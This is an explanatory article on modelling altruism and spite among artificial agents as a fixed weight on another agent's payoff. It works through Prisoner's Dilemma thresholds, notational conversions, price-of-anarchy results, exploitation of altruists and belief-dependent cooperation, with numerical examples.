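# Fixed social-preference weights as a model of altruism and spite among AI agents

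## What is a fixed weight on another agent's payoff?

In economics and game theory, a social preference is a concern for what other agents receive as well as for what one receives oneself. The simplest model multiplies another agent's payoff by a constant, called a weight, and adds the result to the agent's own payoff. If the weight is positive, the agent will give something up so that the other gains, which economists call altruism; if it is negative, the agent will give something up so that the other loses, which they call spite. Economists use the model to explain why people in experiments share money with strangers, or refuse money so that a stranger gets none. Psychologists reached nearly the same formula from a different starting point, and computer scientists now apply it to artificial agents, meaning programs that choose actions in an environment they share with other programs or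 with people. In this literature, an artificial agent is said to "care" about another if its choices fit a formula with a non-zero weight, which does not imply that it has feelings.

### A game and its vocabulary

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each agent at every combination of actions. The payoff, written u, is what an agent receives in its own right: money in a laboratory, points in a video game, a reward signal in machine learning. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or to defect, and they receive the following payoffs (agent 1's comes first in each cell):

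| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have conventional letters: T = 5 for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector. Any numbers in the order T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma.

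An agent's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the other agent does. If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other agent defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is therefore the best response to either action, which makes it a dominant strategy. (A strategy is a plan of action; in a game that the agents play once, with simultaneous moves, it is just a choice of action.) A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, although both agents would be better off if both cooperated. Games with this conflict between individual gain and common benefit are called social dilemmas.

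This assumes that each agent maximises its own payoff in the table, which game theory does not require. Game theory starts from preferences over outcomes, whatever the reasons behind them. As Sobel (2005) points out in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, selfishness is undefined until someone divides the outcome into what each agent receives. If the payoffs in the table already reflected everything the agents want, including any sympathy or malice, there would be nothing left for a weight to represent. The model therefore makes sense only where the payoffs can be stated before considering how the agents value them.

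### The formula

Let α be the weight that agent 1 places on agent 2's payoff. Agent 1 then maximises its subjective utility V:

V₁ = u₁ + αu₂

An agent gives its own payoff a weight of 1 and the other agent's payoff a fixed weight α. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) gives the standard labels: an agent is altruistic if α is positive, selfish if α is zero, and spiteful if α is negative. The weight determines how much of its own payoff an agent will give up to change the other's. An agent with α = 0.5 will give up one unit if the other gains more than two units as a result, and an agent with α = −0.5 will give up one unit if the other loses more than two.

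Three points on the scale deserve a closer look. This is how agent 1 values the four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma at each of them:

| Outcome | Payoffs | V₁ at α = −1 | V₁ at α = 0 | V₁ at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Only agent 1 cooperates | 0, 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At a weight of −1, agent 1 cares only about the gap between the two payoffs, so it is indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At 0, its payoffs are those in the original table. At 1, it cares only about the total, so it doesn't mind which agent receives the 5. The formula allows any weight, but Levine keeps his strictly between −1 and 1 because he assumes that nobody cares more about an opponent's payoff, whether positively or negatively, than about their own.

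With n agents, each may have a separate weight for every other:

Vᵢ = uᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼuⱼ (summing over all agents j other than i)

The weights then fill a table, with a row for each agent that does the valuing and a column for each agent whose payoff is at stake. An invented example:

| | Payoff of 1 | Payoff of 2 | Payoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 |
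| **Agent 3** | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Agents 1 and 2 favour each other, agent 2 would give up some of its own payoff to harm agent 3, and agent 3 slightly favours agent 1, which does not favour it in return. Most applications are much simpler and give each agent a single weight that it applies to every other agent. Levine defends this for his experiments because the subjects interact anonymously and have no basis for distinguishing between opponents.

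The modeller also has to decide whose payoffs count at all, and usually does so without comment when listing the players. In a laboratory, money that the subjects fail to collect goes back to the experimenter, but Levine assumes that subjects regard it as thrown away. Sobel finds this sort of choice more troubling than it looks, and asks why a subject should care about the other subjects and not about the experimenter.

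The formula is also linear, so the tenth unit that the other agent receives counts as much as the first. Levine calls this a convenient approximation for small stakes but unsuitable for large ones. Linearity is attractive when only the other agent's payoff is at stake. An altruistic agent then ranks the options, including gambles, by the other agent's expected payoff, so it never imposes its own attitude to risk on the agent it is trying to help.

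### The same weight in other notations

Papers express the weight in several ways, so their numbers cannot be compared directly. Multiplying everything an agent maximises by the same positive number changes none of its choices, so one can convert between these forms by dividing by the weight on the agent's own payoff. The agent's own payoff then has weight 1, and the weight on the other agent's payoff is α.

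| What the agent maximises | Equivalent weight α on each other agent |
|---|---|
| Own payoff + λ × the average payoff of the others | λ/(n − 1) |
| (1 − m) × own payoff + m × everyone's total | m |
| Own payoff + k × everyone's total | k/(1 + k) |
| (1 − p) × own payoff + p × the other's payoff (two agents) | p/(1 − p) |
| cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × the other's payoff (two agents) | tan θ |

The three notations in the middle are easy to confuse. "Everyone's total" includes the agent's own payoff, so weight on the total is partly weight on that payoff. A parameter value of 0.5 means α = 1/2 if the parameter is m, α = 1/3 if it is k, and α = 1 if it is p.

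*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) puts the weight, λ, on the average payoff of the other agents. The idea of a scale comes from the psychologist Sawyer, who treated altruism as the weight a person places on the welfare of others relative to their own. An agent with λ = 1 values the average payoff of the others as highly as its own. If every agent has λ = −1, the subjective utilities add up to zero at every outcome, so the game is zero-sum. If every agent has λ = n − 1, where n is the number of agents, they all maximise the same total and the game is fully cooperative. In a group of four, this means λ = 3, which is equivalent to a weight of α = 1 on each other agent's payoff.

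Psychologists prefer to use an angle θ, which they call a social value orientation. They plot the agent's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's payoff on the vertical axis, and θ gives the direction the agent wants to move. An agent at 0 degrees is selfish, while 45 degrees corresponds to α = 1 and −45 degrees to α = −1. At 90 degrees the agent cares only about the other's payoff. No finite α can express this case, because the formula always gives the agent's own payoff a weight of 1. Agents with angles beyond 90 degrees prefer lower payoffs for themselves.

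### Where the model comes from

The formula predates game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) studied how two parties agree on a contract when competition does not determine its terms. He suggested in a footnote that each might maximise their own utility plus the other's multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy". As the coefficients grow, the range of possible settlements narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility. In an appendix, he placed most people between egoism and utilitarianism, where a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction". The fraction shrinks with social distance, which anticipates a table of pairwise weights.

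Psychologists first had to separate players' motives from their expectations. A player who defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be selfish or may expect the other player to defect, and the choice alone doesn't reveal which. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock avoided this problem by having subjects choose between preset divisions of money, with no move for the other person to make. Griesinger and Livingston arranged such choices on a circle in 1973, which is where the angle comes from. In economics, Levine credits the constant-weight version to John Ledyard, who discussed it as an explanation of why people contribute to common funds they could benefit from without contributing. Levine's own final model uses weights that change with what a player believes about the opponent's character.

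### The weight depends on the units

An exchange rate between two payoffs depends on the units of both. Suppose a programmer rescales agent 2's payoff so that every 1 becomes a 10, while nothing else in the world changes. Agent 1's choices stay the same only if its weight shrinks from α to α/10. If the programmer forgets to shrink it, agent 1 will behave as though it had become ten times as altruistic, or ten times as spiteful. (Adding a constant to agent 2's payoff does no harm, since it raises V₁ equally at every outcome.)

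The size of a fixed weight on another agent's payoff depends on the units in which the payoffs are measured. For example, suppose one delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel and a robot from another firm earns 100. A weight of 0.1 on the second robot's payoff sounds like mild goodwill, but the first robot would give up nine of its own parcels to let the other deliver one. Changing the scale of the payoffs changes the size of a nonzero weight but not its sign, and a weight of zero stays zero. A weight of 1 can mean that an agent values the other as much as itself only if their payoffs are measured in a common unit.

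Levine states that all players' payoffs must be in the same units, comparable from one person to the next, and he meets this requirement by using money. Economists have long doubted that a common unit exists for anything less tangible. Narens and Luce (1983) quote W. S. Jevons's classic statement of the doubt, that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and nobody could ever discover it if the difference ran in the same ratio in all directions. Edgeworth disagreed and proposed counting the smallest increment of pleasure that a person can notice as one unit, for every person alike. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, have revived the proposal, arguing that the limited accuracy of human perception supplies a scale for comparing people.

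Artificial agents have no obvious equivalent, since a reward function has no threshold of perception. Jevons's difficulty applies to them too, because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a thousand leaves its best course of action unchanged, so its behaviour need not reveal the scale. Villin and Dimitrakakis let every agent's payoff vary between the same two bounds. That keeps the numbers in a similar range but doesn't show that a unit for one agent is worth a unit for another. One could go further and rescale each agent's payoff to run from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best, but then adding a rare jackpot to the environment would change what every weight means. A designer who controls all the agents can declare a unit, such as parcels delivered or dollars saved, but would then be deciding how much each agent's gains matter rather than measuring it.

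### Caring about payoffs or about utilities

The formula attaches the weight to the other agent's payoff. One might object that somebody who really cares about another person wants that person to be satisfied all things considered, including whatever satisfaction the other takes in third parties or in oneself. On that view the weight belongs on the other's subjective utility. Write β for a weight of this kind:

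V₁ = u₁ + β₁V₂

V₂ = u₂ + β₂V₁

Each utility now contains the other, so one has to solve the pair together. Putting the second equation into the first gives V₁ = u₁ + β₁u₂ + β₁β₂V₁, and collecting the terms in V₁ gives

V₁ = (u₁ + β₁u₂)/(1 − β₁β₂)

If β₁β₂ is below 1, the denominator is a positive constant, so dividing by it changes no choices. Agent 1 behaves as if it placed the fixed weight α = β₁ on agent 2's payoff, and agent 2 behaves as if it placed the fixed weight β₂ on agent 1's payoff. The best responses and Nash equilibria are therefore the same in both versions. For example, with β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.4, the only change for agent 1 is that all its utilities are 1.25 times as large.

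The disappearance of β₂ from agent 1's choices can seem wrong. In the online discussion *Taking into account another’s preferences* one participant derived the result and protested that "my intuition screams" for a dependence on the other's weight. But consider what β₂ does. When agent 1 gains one unit, agent 2's utility rises by β₂, which raises agent 1's by a further β₁β₂, and so on in ever smaller echoes. The echoes magnify good and bad outcomes in the same proportion, and the ranking stays as it was. (For the echoes to die away, β₁β₂ must also lie above −1. The algebra does not need this, though the story does.)

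Once β₁β₂ reaches 1, the two versions no longer behave alike. If two agents each place a weight of 1 on the other's payoff, both simply maximise the total. If each places a weight of 1 on the other's utility, the equations have a solution only where u₁ + u₂ = 0, which happens nowhere in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss a pair with weights of 2 each, for which the only solution is Vᵢ = −(uᵢ + 2uⱼ)/3. Two agents that seem devoted to each other would then both want lower payoffs for everyone, a solution Ray and Vohra call absurd. The problem is that the echoes keep growing: a loss of 1 to agent 1 lowers agent 2's utility by 2, which lowers agent 1's by another 4, and so on without limit.

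With three or more agents, a weight on utilities generally corresponds to a different weight on payoffs, even when everything converges. Suppose agent 1 places a weight of β = 0.5 on agent 2's utility, agent 2 places the same weight on agent 3's, and there are no other ties. Agent 1 then acts as if it placed a weight of 0.25 on agent 3's payoff, because that payoff affects agent 2's utility. If instead three agents all place 0.25 on each other's utilities, each acts as if it placed one third on the others' payoffs. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, works out when such a system gives each agent a unique utility at every outcome. The simplest sufficient condition is that the absolute values of each agent's weights on the others add up to less than 1. Weights on payoffs need no such condition, which is a good practical reason to prefer them.

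### Why the model suits artificial agents

A person's α must be inferred from behaviour because it can't be observed directly. Levine inferred it from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. He used the rate of refusals to calculate how many players must be spiteful, and how spiteful. Inferences like this depend on what else one assumes about the subjects. Sobel notes that a generous person might sensibly take all the money she can get in the laboratory and later give it to someone more deserving, and the experimenter would record her as selfish.

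A designer can code u₁ + αu₂ as the reward for an artificial agent that learns from a reward signal. Villin and Dimitrakakis note that researchers who train several agents together already do this. The designer then knows the intended weight exactly and can change it while holding everything else constant, which no experimenter can do with a person. She can also give the agents access to one another's payoffs. Villin and Dimitrakakis have to assume this access, because agents still learning the others' payoffs would change their behaviour as they learned.

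An agent trained with a weight in its reward may not act exactly according to that weight. An agent built on a general-purpose language model will often have no weight written in its code. Researchers then have to infer any weight it has from its behavior, much as Levine did with his bargainers.

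## How do positive weights change what agents do in a game?

A designer who gives agents a positive weight on one another's payoffs usually hopes they will cooperate where selfish agents would not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they will if the weight is large enough, and one can calculate exactly how large. In some other games a positive weight changes nothing, and in a few it leaves the agents with lower payoffs than if they were all selfish.

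### Two thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose agent 1 expects agent 2 to cooperate. If agent 1 cooperates too, each receives R, and agent 1 values this at R + αR. If agent 1 defects, it receives T while agent 2 receives S, and it values this at T + αS. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

The numerator is what agent 1 gives up by cooperating, and the denominator is what agent 2 gains as a result. If agent 1 instead expects agent 2 to defect, it compares S + αT with P + αP, and cooperating is at least as good if

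α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P)

With the payoffs of the previous section (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the threshold is 2/3 against a cooperator and 1/4 against a defector. An agent needs less altruism to cooperate with a defector because doing so lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3.

If both agents have a weight of 0.5, which lies between the two thresholds, their subjective utilities are:

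| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Each agent now wants to do the opposite of what the other does, which game theorists call Chicken. In one equilibrium agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects, and in another they swap roles. Either way the payoffs add up to 5, against 2 for a pair of selfish agents and 6 for mutual cooperation. The agent that cooperates receives 0, less than the 1 it would have had in a selfish pair. In a third equilibrium, each agent cooperates with probability 2/3 and receives about 2.56 on average. Unlike selfish agents, these agents have to guess what the other will do, and if each expects the other to cooperate, both defect.

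Changing the payoffs can reverse the pattern. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, cooperating with a cooperator costs 1 and gives the other 4, so the threshold is 1/4. Cooperating with a defector costs 2 and gives the other 3, so the threshold is 2/3. At a weight of 0.5 the subjective utilities are:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 1, 3.5 |
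| **Agent 1 defects** | 3.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Here each agent prefers to match the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the game is a Stag Hunt. The agents are altruistic enough to cooperate if each expects the other to cooperate, but their altruism doesn't give them that expectation.

The pattern depends on how the temptation to exploit a cooperator, T − R, compares with the fear of being exploited, P − S. If temptation is larger, the threshold against a cooperator is higher, and weights between the two thresholds produce Chicken. If fear is larger, weights between the thresholds produce a Stag Hunt. If temptation and fear are equal, the thresholds coincide. This happens when each agent chooses whether to give up c so that the other gains b. Both thresholds are then c/b, and an agent's choice doesn't depend on what it expects the other to do.

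Leaving aside equilibria in which agents randomise, the two examples compare as follows when both agents have the same weight:

| Weight | Equilibria with 5, 3, 1, 0 | Equilibria with 4, 3, 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect | Both defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One cooperates, the other defects | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Above 2/3 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

Even a weight of 1 does not always rule out mutual defection. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = −1, an agent needs a weight above 3/2 to prefer cooperating against a defector. Two agents with a weight of 1 care only about their total payoff, and they can both keep defecting because that total is 4 and would fall to 3 if only one of them cooperated.

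### How much altruism a game requires

The same reasoning extends to larger groups. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) look for the smallest weight at which the outcome with the highest total payoff becomes a Nash equilibrium. They put the weight on everyone's total, so their figures need converting to α. Once the best outcome is an equilibrium, it remains one as α rises towards 1. No agent can increase the total by departing from that outcome, so caring more about the total never makes departing more attractive.

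In a Prisoner's Dilemma with n agents, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises each other agent's payoff by b. To be willing to cooperate, an agent must put a weight of at least c/(b(n − 1)) on each other agent's payoff. If c = 1 and b = 2, each agent needs a weight of 1/2 in a two-agent game but only 1/18 in a ten-agent game, because cooperating then benefits nine others.

In a public goods game, by contrast, the required weight rises with the number of agents. Each agent decides how much to pay into a common fund, and an authority multiplies the fund by M and divides it equally among all n agents. A contributor gets back only M/n of each unit it pays in. Converting Apt and Schäfer's result gives a required weight of (n − M)/(M(n − 1)). With M = 2, this is 1/3 for four agents and about 0.49 for a hundred, and it approaches 1/2 as the group grows. The weight rises because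 the same total benefit is split among more agents, so less of it returns to the contributor. Whether larger groups need more altruism or less therefore depends on whether each added agent increases the total benefit or only takes a share of a fixed one.

In some games, agents reach the best outcome only when their weights are 1. One of Apt and Schäfer's examples is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much of the same product to make and the price falls as total output rises. If the firms are maximising their joint profit and one of them produces slightly more, its own profit rises roughly in proportion to the extra output, while joint profit falls only in proportion to the square of that increase. At any weight below 1, the firm's gain therefore outweighs its concern for the lost joint profit if the increase is small enough. The firms may still come closer to the best outcome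 as their weights rise.

### Games in which the weight makes no difference

Suppose that two rescue robots must search the same site to be of any use. If both go to site A, each receives 10; if both go to site B, each receives 6; if they split up, each receives nothing. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game, because the agents' payoffs are identical at every outcome. Writing u for the common payoff, agent 1 maximises

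V₁ = u + αu = (1 + α)u

When two agents always receive the same payoff, giving the other's payoff a weight α above −1 multiplies every utility by the same positive number, 1 + α, so neither agent's choices change. At a weight of 1, the robots value the outcomes at 20, 12 and 0 instead of 10, 6 and 0. If each expects the other to go to site B, going to site A alone is still worth 0, so meeting at B remains an equilibrium. With n agents, the factor is 1 + (n − 1)α, and choices stay the same as long as it is positive.

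Altruism can't help the robots settle on the better site because each already wants exactly what the other wants. They need a way to predict each other's choices, such as a message or a convention.

Altruism can help a little more if the agents prefer different meeting places. Suppose that meeting at A gives agent 1 a payoff of 2 and agent 2 a payoff of 1, while meeting at B gives the reverse. At a weight of 1, both agents value either meeting at 3, so they no longer disagree about where to meet. They still have to pick the same place, though, and two agents trying to be considerate can fail to do so as easily as two selfish ones.

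### When more altruism lowers the total

Altruism can lower the agents' total payoff. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts, 2006) describes two ways this can happen. Altruism can create a coordination problem where selfish agents had none, as it does when a weight of 0.5 turns the first Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken. Agents that care about others, but less than about themselves, can also end up with a lower total than selfish agents even when there is no coordination problem.

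The second claim is more surprising, but an invented game shows how it can be true. Two agents share a job. Agent 1 decides whether to help agent 2 with its part, and agent 2 simultaneously decides whether to work or slack off.

| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 helps** | 10, 6 | 0, 12 |
| **Agent 1 does not help** | 11, 3 | 4, 0 |

If both agents are selfish, agent 1 never helps, because it gets 11 by not helping and 10 by helping if agent 2 works, and 4 rather than 0 if agent 2 slacks. Without help, agent 2 does better by working, so the two agents' payoffs total 14.

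When both agents have a weight of 0.5, agent 1 helps whether agent 2 works or slacks. Helping a worker is worth 10 + 3 = 13 to agent 1, compared with 12.5 for not helping, and helping a slacker is worth 6, compared with 4. Agent 2 then prefers to slack, because with help, slacking is worth 12 to it and working is worth 6 + 5 = 11. This is the only equilibrium, and the total payoff has fallen to 12. At a weight of 1, agent 1 still helps and agent 2 works, for a total of 16.

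Agent 1 starts helping at a weight of 1/3, but agent 2 needs a weight of 0.6 before it will work rather than live off that help. Between those weights, the agents are altruistic enough to offer help but not altruistic enough to avoid exploiting it. A designer who raised the weight from 0 to 0.5 and saw the total fall might reasonably blame altruism, although in this game raising the weight above 0.6 would have solved the problem.

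*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) shows that altruism can lower everyone's payoff even when the agents have identical roles, unlike those in the previous game. The Stag Hunt version of the Prisoner's Dilemma (4, 3, 1, −1) provides an example. At weights between 1/4 and 2/3, it has a third equilibrium, in which each agent cooperates with probability (2 − 3α)/(1 + α). At a weight of 0.3, this probability is about 0.85 and each agent's average payoff is 2.56. At a weight of 0.6, the probability is only 0.125 and the average payoff is 1.14. The probability falls because each agent must be indifferent between its two actions in this equilibrium, and more altruistic agents reach indifference when the other agent cooperates less often.

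This equilibrium is unstable, however. If either agent becomes slightly more confident that the other will cooperate, it will want to cooperate for certain, and if it becomes slightly less confident, it will want to defect. Milchtaich proves that in games with identical positions, when the weight rises gradually and the equilibrium shifts gradually with it, the total can fall only if the equilibrium is unstable.

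In one of Milchtaich's examples, a very large population contributes to a public good. Each member puts a weight r on the amount of the good that its own contribution produces and 1 − r on its own payoff, so it is willing to contribute if an extra unit produces more than (1 − r)/r units of the good. This threshold is 3 units at r = 1/4 and 2 at r = 1/3. With diminishing returns, the output of an extra unit falls from 3 to 2 only after people have contributed more, so greater altruism goes with larger contributions. With increasing returns, an extra unit produces 2 units at a lower level of contributions than it produces 3, so the new equilibrium has smaller contributions. But the population would not stay there for long, because under increasing returns a small rise in contributions makes everybody want to contribute still more.

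Because of the theorem, small changes are less of a concern in symmetrical games. The same reassurance doesn't extend to the helping game, where the agents' roles differ and the outcome changes abruptly at a weight of 1/3.

### Congestion and shared costs

Computer scientists usually measure how bad outcomes can get across a class of games by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium achieves the lowest possible total cost. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, calculate it for agents that place a weight α, between 0 and 1, on one another's costs.

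In a cost-sharing game, everyone who uses a facility pays an equal share of its cost. Suppose four agents, each with a weight of 0.5, share a facility that costs 8 when an equivalent one costs 1. Each pays 2. An agent that switched alone would pay 1, saving 1, but the other three would then have to cover the full 8, raising their combined bill from 6 to 8. The agent counts that increase of 2 at half its size, which exactly cancels its own saving. It therefore has no reason to switch, and all four stay at a facility that costs eight times as much as the alternative.

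Four selfish agents would leave the expensive facility if it cost more than 4. In general, the worst-case ratio is n for selfish agents and n/(1 − α) for altruistic ones, and the altruistic ratio grows without limit as α approaches 1. It is higher because altruistic agents consider how leaving would affect the agents left behind, but not the benefit of all leaving together.

The increase is smaller in congestion games, where agents choose routes and each road slows as more of them use it. If delays grow linearly with the number of users, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 5/2 for selfish agents to 3 at a weight of 1. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved this bound earlier, and Chen and colleagues construct a small network that reaches it.

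Agents with a weight of 1, which count each other's delays as much as their own, can still get stuck on routes that are worse for all of them. Suppose a network has three main roads and three side roads. Each vehicle's delay is twice the number of vehicles on a main road and equal to the number on a side road. Three agents could each take their own main road and side road, for a delay of 3 each. If each instead takes a longer route over two main roads and its own side road, so that every main road carries two vehicles, each agent's delay is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. An agent that switches back to its short route alone joins a main road that both others use and a side road that one of them uses. Its own delay falls to 8, but the others' total delay rises by 5 on the roads it joins and falls by 4 on the roads it leaves, a net increase of 1. A selfish agent would switch, but an agent with a weight of 1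 has no reason to, because its gain equals the others' loss, so the group's total delay stays at 27 instead of 9.

In other classes of games, greater altruism leaves the worst case unchanged or improves it:

| Type of game | Selfish agents | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the cost of facilities (n agents) | n | 2n | no limit |
| Routes with linear delays | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Building facilities with diminishing returns | 2 | 2 | 2 |
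| Choosing a single road or machine with linear delays | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In the last row, each agent picks one road, or one machine to run a job on. The improvement holds only if agents choose definite actions. If they may randomise, the worst case stays at 2 or more regardless of the weight. Chen and colleagues also consider a mix of full altruists and selfish agents on single roads, and the bound on the worst case again falls from 4/3 to 1 as the share of altruists rises.

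These figures describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game in each class, and the worst game for selfish agents need not be the worst for altruists, so they don't show that altruism would slow traffic on any particular network. The best equilibrium tends to improve with altruism. For routes with linear delays, Chen and colleagues prove that its total delay is at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. Altruism makes agents less willing to disturb one another, which preserves both efficient and wasteful arrangements. If a designer can start the agents in a good arrangement, altruism will help keep them there, but it may not help them find one themselves.

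### Exploitation and punishment

The agents in these examples harm one another by accident, but economists who study families have worried more about people who deliberately exploit altruists. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, dispute the view that altruism makes groups more productive or helps families allocate resources better. They argue that altruists are easy to exploit and have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish those who break them.

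Positive weights can make punishment fail, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Selfish agents that meet repeatedly can keep each other cooperating by threatening to answer defection with defection. The threat is credible because a selfish agent gets 1 from defecting against a defector and 0 from cooperating. For an agent with a weight of 0.5, defecting in return is worth 1.5 and continuing to cooperate is worth 2.5. An opponent that knows this can defect and expect to go unpunished.

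How much this matters depends on the threshold against a defector. In the Stag Hunt version that threshold is 2/3, so agents with a weight of 0.5 can still credibly threaten to defect in return. In the first game, altruism removes that threat but makes another possible. One agent defecting while the other cooperates is an equilibrium at a weight of 0.5, so the victim could insist on being the one that defects from then on. The offender would then get a subjective utility of 2.5 per round instead of the 4.5 it had from mutual cooperation. Bernheim and Stark's argument is therefore best read as showing that altruism can make agreements harder to keep. That is enough to refute the view they are attacking, but it doesn't show that altruists are generally worse at keeping agreements.

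Exploitation also depends on what the altruist controls. Suppose a parent puts a weight of 0.5 on a selfish child's payoff, and each person's payoff is the logarithm of the money they end up with, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty. The parent moves last and decides how much to give the child. The parent's best choice is to give the child enough to end up with one third of the family's money, unless the child already has more.

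Suppose the parent has 80 and the child has 10, and the parent's transfer raises the child to 30. If the child could take another 10 at a loss of 30 to the parent, doing so would cut the family total from 90 to 70, and the child would end up with about 23 after the parent adjusts the transfer. The child therefore leaves the parent's money alone out of pure self-interest. Economists call this result the rotten kid theorem, a name from Gary Becker's work on the family.

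But suppose the parent has 90 and the child can earn 30 by working. If the child stays idle, the parent gives it 30. If it works, the family has 120 and the child ends up with 40. Earning 30 leaves the child only 10 better off, so it may well decide that working isn't worth the effort, though it would have worked if it had no parent to fall back on. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. The parent can compensate for differences in money but can't take back the child's leisure.

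In *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, Dijkstra (2007) points out that the same framework fits economic policy, where a welfare-maximising government is the altruist and private individuals are the selfish agents.

An altruist who expects to be exploited may try to prevent it, but Bernheim and Stark note that the preventive measures can be undesirable too. For instance, a parent might spend money early on things of little value so that nothing is left for the child to count on. Everyone could then be worse off than in a family of egoists, even though nobody was exploited.

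### Beliefs about the other agent's weight

An altruistic agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma often has to predict what the other agent will do, and the other agent's weight is one of the things it would like to know. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies agents that know their own weights and have only beliefs about each other's. Let q be the probability that an agent assigns to the other cooperating. It cooperates if its weight is at least

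[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)]

The numerator is the agent's expected loss from cooperating, and the denominator is the other agent's expected gain. At q = 1 and q = 0, the formula gives the two thresholds derived above. The other agent's weight does not appear in the formula, so knowing that weight is useful only for estimating q.

In equilibrium, agents' beliefs must match what agents actually do. If everyone believes that 60 per cent of agents cooperate, 60 per cent must have weights above the resulting cutoff. Where temptation outweighs fear, only one belief meets this condition in a symmetric equilibrium. Hashidate gives an example with T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, in which weights are spread evenly between the two thresholds of 1/9 and 1. About 57 per cent of agents cooperate in equilibrium, but they may have difficulty reaching that rate. If they start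 by expecting 50 per cent to cooperate, 64 per cent will. If they then expect 64 per cent, the rate drops back to 50 per cent, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

Where fear exceeds temptation, the same population can have two equilibria. Suppose T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, with weights spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. If everyone expects defection, an agent needs a weight of 1 to cooperate, and almost no one has one that high. If everyone expects cooperation, a weight of 1/3 is enough, and everyone has at least that. The payoffs and the distribution of weights are the same in both cases, and the agents know the distribution. An observer who judged their altruism by their cooperation rate would be badly wrong.

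The two equilibria are not equally robust, though. If agents believe 10 per cent of the others will cooperate, the cutoff formula implies that about 14 per cent will. If they then expect 14 per cent, 20 per cent will cooperate, and the rate keeps climbing until everyone does. In this example, universal defection lasts only while agents expect no cooperation at all, but a different distribution of weights could make it more stable.

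Hashidate also compares the theory with an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues, who kept T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1 and varied the reward for mutual cooperation. Cooperation increased with the reward, as one would expect if people had positive weights. A tougher test is to assume that the subjects' beliefs were accurate and put the observed cooperation rates into the cutoff formula:

| Reward R | Share who cooperated | Implied cutoff |
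|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.34 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.20 |

From R = 4 onwards, cooperation rises as the cutoff falls, which makes sense. The first step is harder to explain because cooperation rose by about half while the cutoff hardly changed. Fixed weights could explain this only if an implausibly large share of subjects had weights in a tiny interval around 0.39. Perhaps the subjects misjudged one another, or perhaps a fixed weight was only part of what motivated them.

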